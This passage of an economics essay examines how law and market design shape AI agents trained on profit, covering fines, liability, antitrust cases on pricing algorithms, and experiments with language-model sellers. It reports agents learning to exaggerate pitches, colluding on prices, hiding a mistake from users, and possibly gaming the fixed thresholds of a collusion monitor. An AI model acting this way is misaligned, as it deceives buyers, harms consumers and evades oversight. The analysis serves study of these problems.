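Some corrections to the reward pay for themselves. Refunds and lost customers cost the firm money even if the reward omits them, so a firm that leaves them out trains its agent on a bad estimate of its own profit. It can correct this without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and gain an advantage over those that don't.

Other corrections give up real profit. In the worked example without refunds, a seller that trains its agent to be honest earns $40 less than a rival that lets its agent exaggerate. This disadvantage lasts if buyers can't tell the pitches apart before they pay, and if disappointed buyers wouldn't have come back anyway or lose trust in all sellers equally. The firm may also not notice what it gains from honesty. When users asked Li and colleagues' role-playing agents about a hidden mistake, the agents trained with the adapting monitor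 were far more honest than those with ordinary training, but they scored lower on the original reward.

How much a firm loses by penalizing misconduct depends on how much of its success came from that misconduct. In El and Zou's experiment, false claims could explain only a small part of Llama's success, so a seller that removed them could have kept most of the benefit of training. One trained buyer in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study got the same price without sending any messages, so it could have been penalized for lying without paying more.

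Pricing is a partial exception, because acting alone can be an advantage. A seller that undercuts its rivals' high prices can earn more until they respond, and buyers benefit too.

Customers don't reward a firm for causing less harm to outsiders unless some are willing to pay extra. Suppose cleaner delivery adds 50 cents to the $6 cost of a product. A firm that sells the product for $10 still makes $3.50 on each sale. If competition has pushed the price down to $6.20, the firm loses 30 cents on each sale. Alchian's argument implies that the firms with uncorrected rewards will survive in that market, unless something such as a tax makes all firms pay for the harm.

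## Changing the market's rules

A seller that pays an extra 50 cents per product for cleaner delivery is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. If the government charges every seller $1 for each polluting delivery, the cleaner seller's costs are 50 cents lower per sale than those of its polluting rivals, however hard they compete. An agent trained on profit would then learn to choose cleaner delivery without any change to its reward function, because the charge reduces the profit on polluting deliveries.

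### A charge on sales and a fine for exaggeration

Suppose each sale of the $10 product in the earlier example does $1 of harm to outsiders, and the government charges the seller that dollar. Per 100 visitors, the honest pitch then earns $120 − $30 = $90 and the exaggerated one earns $160 − $40 = $120. The seller now pays for the harm to outsiders, but its agent will still learn to exaggerate. A higher charge doesn't help, because the exaggerated pitch sells more units and so earns more at any charge below the $4 margin. At $4, neither pitch earns anything.

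The government also has to know roughly how large the harm is. If it charged only 20 cents, the seller would pay and keep polluting, because cleaner delivery costs 50 cents. If it charged $7 and no cleaner method existed, each product would cost the seller $13, more than the $12 it is worth to an honest buyer. The sale would then not take place, even though it would add $5 to welfare.

Exaggeration needs a penalty that depends on the pitch. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders compare their gain with the average cost of punishment. A fine F with a probability of detection d deters an offence with gain g if

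dF > g.

Exaggerating gains the seller $40 per 100 visitors. If the authorities detect 5% of such cases, the fine has to exceed $800 to deter the seller. Compensating the misled buyers would cost the seller $60 when caught, or $3 on average. Even triple damages, which American antitrust law allows victims to claim, would deter the seller only if the chance of detection exceeded 22%.

Becker pointed out that a higher fine costs the state less than more inspectors. But false alarms are a problem here, as they are when the penalty is part of the reward. If the authorities wrongly fine 2% of honest sellers, honesty pays better only when the fine exceeds $1,333, and at that level honest sellers lose an average of about $27 of their $120. A small seller may also be unable to pay such a large fine.

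Rare fines are also a problem when an agent learns only from results, because the agent, unlike a manager who can read the law, discovers a fine only by incurring it. If exaggeration has a 5% chance of being detected per 100 visitors, the agent has a 36% chance of exaggerating to 2,000 visitors without a fine. Training that records only which of two pitches did better, as El and Zou's did, would ignore the size of the fine. Exaggeration would win about 19 comparisons out of 20 whether the fine was $800 or $8 million.

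Real penalties can also come long after training. Amazon settled with the FTC about nine years after it introduced its Iliad cancellation process. A fine usually affects what an agent learns only if the firm estimates the average cost in advance and subtracts it from the reward. The law therefore influences the agent mainly through the people who choose its reward.

### Who pays when an agent breaks the rules

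The main argument for making the firm that deploys an agent liable for what it does is that the agent has no money of its own, and the firm can change its reward, restrict its actions or switch it off. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented companies that develop or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

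The deploying firm may know little about an agent it bought from a vendor. The vendor chose the training and can correct a fault for every customer at once, so there is a case for making the vendor liable too. But if only the vendor is liable, the deploying firm has no reason to give the agent careful instructions.

Some proposals would also make the responsible manager personally liable. This could help when a company has too little money to pay an adequate fine, or when a manager collects a bonus and leaves before the company is fined. But if liability depends on what managers knew, they can protect themselves by not investigating. Holding them liable regardless of what they knew removes that advantage, but it punishes some managers who took reasonable care and may discourage them from using agents that would have benefited customers.

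### Why antitrust law looks for an agreement

The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A firm that raises its price on its own generally breaks no law, even if it expects its rivals to follow. One reason is that a court can order firms to stop making agreements, but it can't sensibly order a firm to ignore a rival's published price. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that American law therefore does not cover algorithms that learn to collude without human involvement, and he proposed banning pricing algorithms with certain properties.

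The most important American case so far avoided this gap because the landlords shared a supplier, so the U.S. Department of Justice did not have to show that any algorithm had learned to collude. RealPage's software recommends rents to competing landlords. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software drew on those landlords' confidential data, including rental applications, signed leases and renewal offers. The department alleged that the landlords had agreed to share this information through RealPage and, by adopting the software, to align how they set rents. It also said that rules called guardrails overrode the software's ordinary calculations in ways that tended to push rents up.

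In May 2026, a federal judge approved the government's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's software can no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend rents, apart from narrow exceptions. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It also can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

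These restrictions target the exchange of confidential information, but agents can keep prices high using public information alone. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms used only past prices, and German petrol stations have to publish their prices. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents charged less when one of them had no access to its rival's prices, but a rule against using private data would not have hidden those prices.

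Another term requires any limits that the software places on rent increases and decreases to be symmetrical. This prevents settings that restrict cuts more than increases, but it also prevents a landlord from allowing large cuts and only small increases, which would be good for tenants.

RealPage paid no damages in the federal settlement and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025). Renters had separately sued the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reports that a court approved settlements of those claims in October, with nearly $360 million going to renters. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that pricing algorithms cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023. If the true cost was at least half that, the renters' settlements come to less than a fifth of one year's overcharge, which would be a weak deterrent by Becker's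 reasoning. The federal restrictions and the defendants' legal costs add to the deterrent.

Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines, although the renters' settlements bar them from claiming damages on behalf of their residents. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District's case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

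### New laws on shared algorithms

California's law on pricing algorithms, Assembly Bill 325, took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* describes as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The definition includes public data, so it is broader than the restrictions on RealPage. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

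The law still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that it may therefore add little in practice to what was already illegal. It does make lawsuits easier to start. A complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to the California Energy Commission's (2026) summary of the law. This could matter for algorithms, because high prices that rivals reached separately may look the same from outside as prices they agreed on.

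California's law does not affect firms that use only their own software, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. Two shops that each trained a separate agent would not break it, even if both ended up charging far more than the competitive price. The California Law Revision Commission has recommended also outlawing anticompetitive conduct by single companies. Such a law might cover a seller that manipulates its rivals' algorithms on its own, conduct that Hartline argued is not collusion.

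New York's law is narrower because it covers only residential rents, but broader because it treats a landlord's use of a coordinating algorithm as an unlawful agreement if the landlord acts "knowingly or with reckless disregard", according to Rosen (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing*. Nobody has to prove a separate conspiracy. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) adds that the law can also apply to companies that license the software.

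RealPage challenged the New York law as a restriction on free speech. A federal judge considered the company "marginally" likely to succeed and temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage was opposing that request in late October 2026, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. That article describes the order as blocking only part of the law.

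New York has had more success with a disclosure rule. Businesses that use an algorithm and personal data to set a price have to tell the customer. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* reports that a federal court dismissed a retail association's lawsuit against the rule in October 2025. The notice may help someone who can shop elsewhere, but it can't protect buyers from a high price that every seller charges everyone.

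### Auditing prices instead of looking for an agreement

A regulator could also test whether a seller's prices make sense as an independent attempt to earn money. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes such an audit. It uses data from the seller's pricing algorithm to estimate how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, given the market conditions at the time. Economists call this missed profit "regret". An algorithm that adapts well to the market has little regret, so high regret is a warning sign.

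In the standard market, a seller charging 1.74 against a rival at the same price could earn about 8% more by charging 1.59. With enough data, an auditor could detect this missed profit without knowing whether the price comes from threats, poor exploration or a secret agreement, and without interpreting the algorithm's reasoning.

The audit would also help with the collusion without threats that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues described. In the earlier example, the seller that learned to charge just under 1 would pass, because it responds well to its rival's random prices. The rival, which is the seller keeping prices high, would fail, because it earns only 0.20 on average when it could earn almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the first seller.

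The data for such an audit can be hard to get, because an algorithm that charges 1.74 every day has no record of what would have happened at 1.59. Hartline, Long and Zhang's approach makes sellers responsible for collecting enough evidence to pass, which in practice means trying different prices. This costs a little profit, but it might also help algorithms that explore too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Sellers would still have an incentive to tamper with the records, so an auditor would need to check them against actual sales.

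### Steering buyers to the cheaper seller

A marketplace can make price cuts more profitable without accusing anyone of collusion. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that show a seller's products to more buyers when the seller cuts its prices.

Suppose a platform shows buyers in the standard market only the cheaper seller and picks one at random if prices are equal. When both sellers charge 1.74, each earns 0.27 on average. A seller that cuts its price by one cent is the only one buyers see and can earn about 0.55. The gain from undercutting is more than ten times as large as when buyers see both products.

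But buyers lose some choice. With logit demand, a single product at 1.74 gives them a surplus of 0.34, compared with 0.47 when they can choose between two. They gain from the rule only if it pushes the price below about 1.57. Johnson and colleagues' simulations with Q-learning sellers suggest that simple rules may not lower the price enough, because the algorithms can take turns being the cheaper seller and share the profits. More elaborate rules, which were based partly on past prices and favoured one seller over another, disrupted the turn-taking and produced low prices.

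Johnson and colleagues found that steering could also benefit the platform. But this depends on how the platform earns money. Affonso's platform earned money from sellers' bids and learned to steer in ways that harmed buyers. A rule based on price alone can also reward a seller for cutting quality that buyers can't check.

### Two tests with language-model sellers

In 2026, two experiments tried to lower prices or restore competition among language models told to maximise profit. Neither experiment trained the models on the profit they earned. *Institutional AI* used a market with two sellers and two products. The sellers chose how much of each product to supply, and could divide the market by each concentrating on one product. The paper tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other.

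In one condition, the prompt included a ban on collusion. In another, a program monitored output and market shares for signs that the sellers had divided the market, and penalised them according to fixed rules. A seller first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Repeated violations could lead to suspension from the market. Each round, the sellers received a notice with their status and instructions for returning to good standing.

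| Condition | Average collusion score (0–4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Each condition had 90 runs. The penalties lowered the average score for all six pairs of models, but the written ban made GPT-5 Mini's score worse when it faced a copy of itself. The threat of penalties was seldom enough on its own, since the program issued a warning or fine in 81 of the 90 runs.

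The main weakness is that the collusion score uses the same two measures as the program that imposed the penalties: how concentrated each market was and how much each seller specialised. The agents could escape punishment by changing those figures without competing harder. With the demand and costs that Lin and colleagues reported for the original version of this experiment, both sellers could cut their output of both products by 18% and keep the same market shares. Prices would rise from about $63 to $70, and each seller would earn nearly 10% more, but the score would still show no collusion. *Institutional AI* reports that total profits fell, which makes it less likely that this happened on a large scale, though the fines may account for part of the fall. The paper also warns that agents might game fixed thresholds.

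The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, because no group received the notices without the fines. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of money alone. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices in the standard market, with the two sets of instructions from Fish and colleagues. Garra tried a warning that the market was monitored, a hidden deduction from profit, and a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47.

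The deduction was modelled on antitrust damages. A seller was more likely to pay the further prices rose above the competitive level, and the amount grew with its accumulated overcharges. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognised it.

| Condition | Price with the warning about profitability | Price with the reminder about undercutting |
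|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning about monitoring | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 |

With the profitability instructions, hidden damages brought prices close to the competitive level of 1.47, although late in the runs the damages took less than 5% of profit on average. The third seller lowered prices further, to below the three-seller market's competitive level of 1.38. Some of that drop is the ordinary effect of having another seller, and real regulators can't easily add a seller to a market.

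Each price in the table comes from only seven runs, and Garra's statistical tests compare the two sets of instructions, not the interventions. The gap between 1.58 with a warning and 1.51 with damages could be due to chance. With the reminder about undercutting, prices were below the competitive level from the start, so there was no overpricing to correct.

Garra based the design on Harrington's earlier work on human cartels. In Harrington's model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same for a small overcharge and a large one. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower the price. A fixed fine above Becker's threshold can still prevent a cartel from forming.

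### Rules for pages and feeds

Hidden fees are easier to regulate than tacit collusion because an inspector can see them on the page. Since May 2025, an FTC rule has required American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise. This removes the disadvantage an honest ticket site faces when its rivals add fees at checkout. But the rule covers only mandatory fees, so an agent trained on profit could learn to move charges into optional extras. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, the extra money came from parking and telephone charges, which guests could avoid.

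Subscription cancellation has proved harder to regulate. In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have made canceling a subscription as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. An older law, which the FTC used against Amazon, still requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms clearly, obtain consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A broad standard like "simple" leaves companies unsure what is legal, but it is harder to evade than a list of forbidden button designs.

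The European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks such as harm to mental health, and can face fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. In February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. TikTok can respond to this view, which imposes no penalty.

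The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design in a wider range of consumer services. In its work programme, it scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on the text, so the act does not yet bind any company.

American courts have begun to hear injury claims over addictive design. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so these lawsuits focus on features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a consumer-protection case about children's safety on its platforms.

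The Los Angeles award is tiny compared with either company's revenue, but thousands of similar claims could make the same design expensive. The award is still a poor guide for training a ranking system because it doesn't show which feature or extra minute of viewing caused the injury. Lawsuits also leave out people who are harmed without using the product. The students studied by Bursztyn and colleagues would have paid to remove TikTok from the whole campus, but someone who stays off the app and feels left out has no obvious claim against TikTok.

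A rule that applies to a whole group could address that harm. Since December 2025, Australia has required major social networks to keep under-16s from holding accounts. If the rule works, a teenager without an account is no longer the only one in class. But those who obey may be worse off than before if many classmates get around it.

Banning a feature does not change what a platform's ranking system is trained to maximize. A platform that removes autoplay but still trains that system on viewing time will keep looking for other ways to hold people's attention. The Digital Services Act goes a little further by requiring the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. But Facebook's chronological feed showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources, and users who never change the setting will still get the feed trained on engagement.
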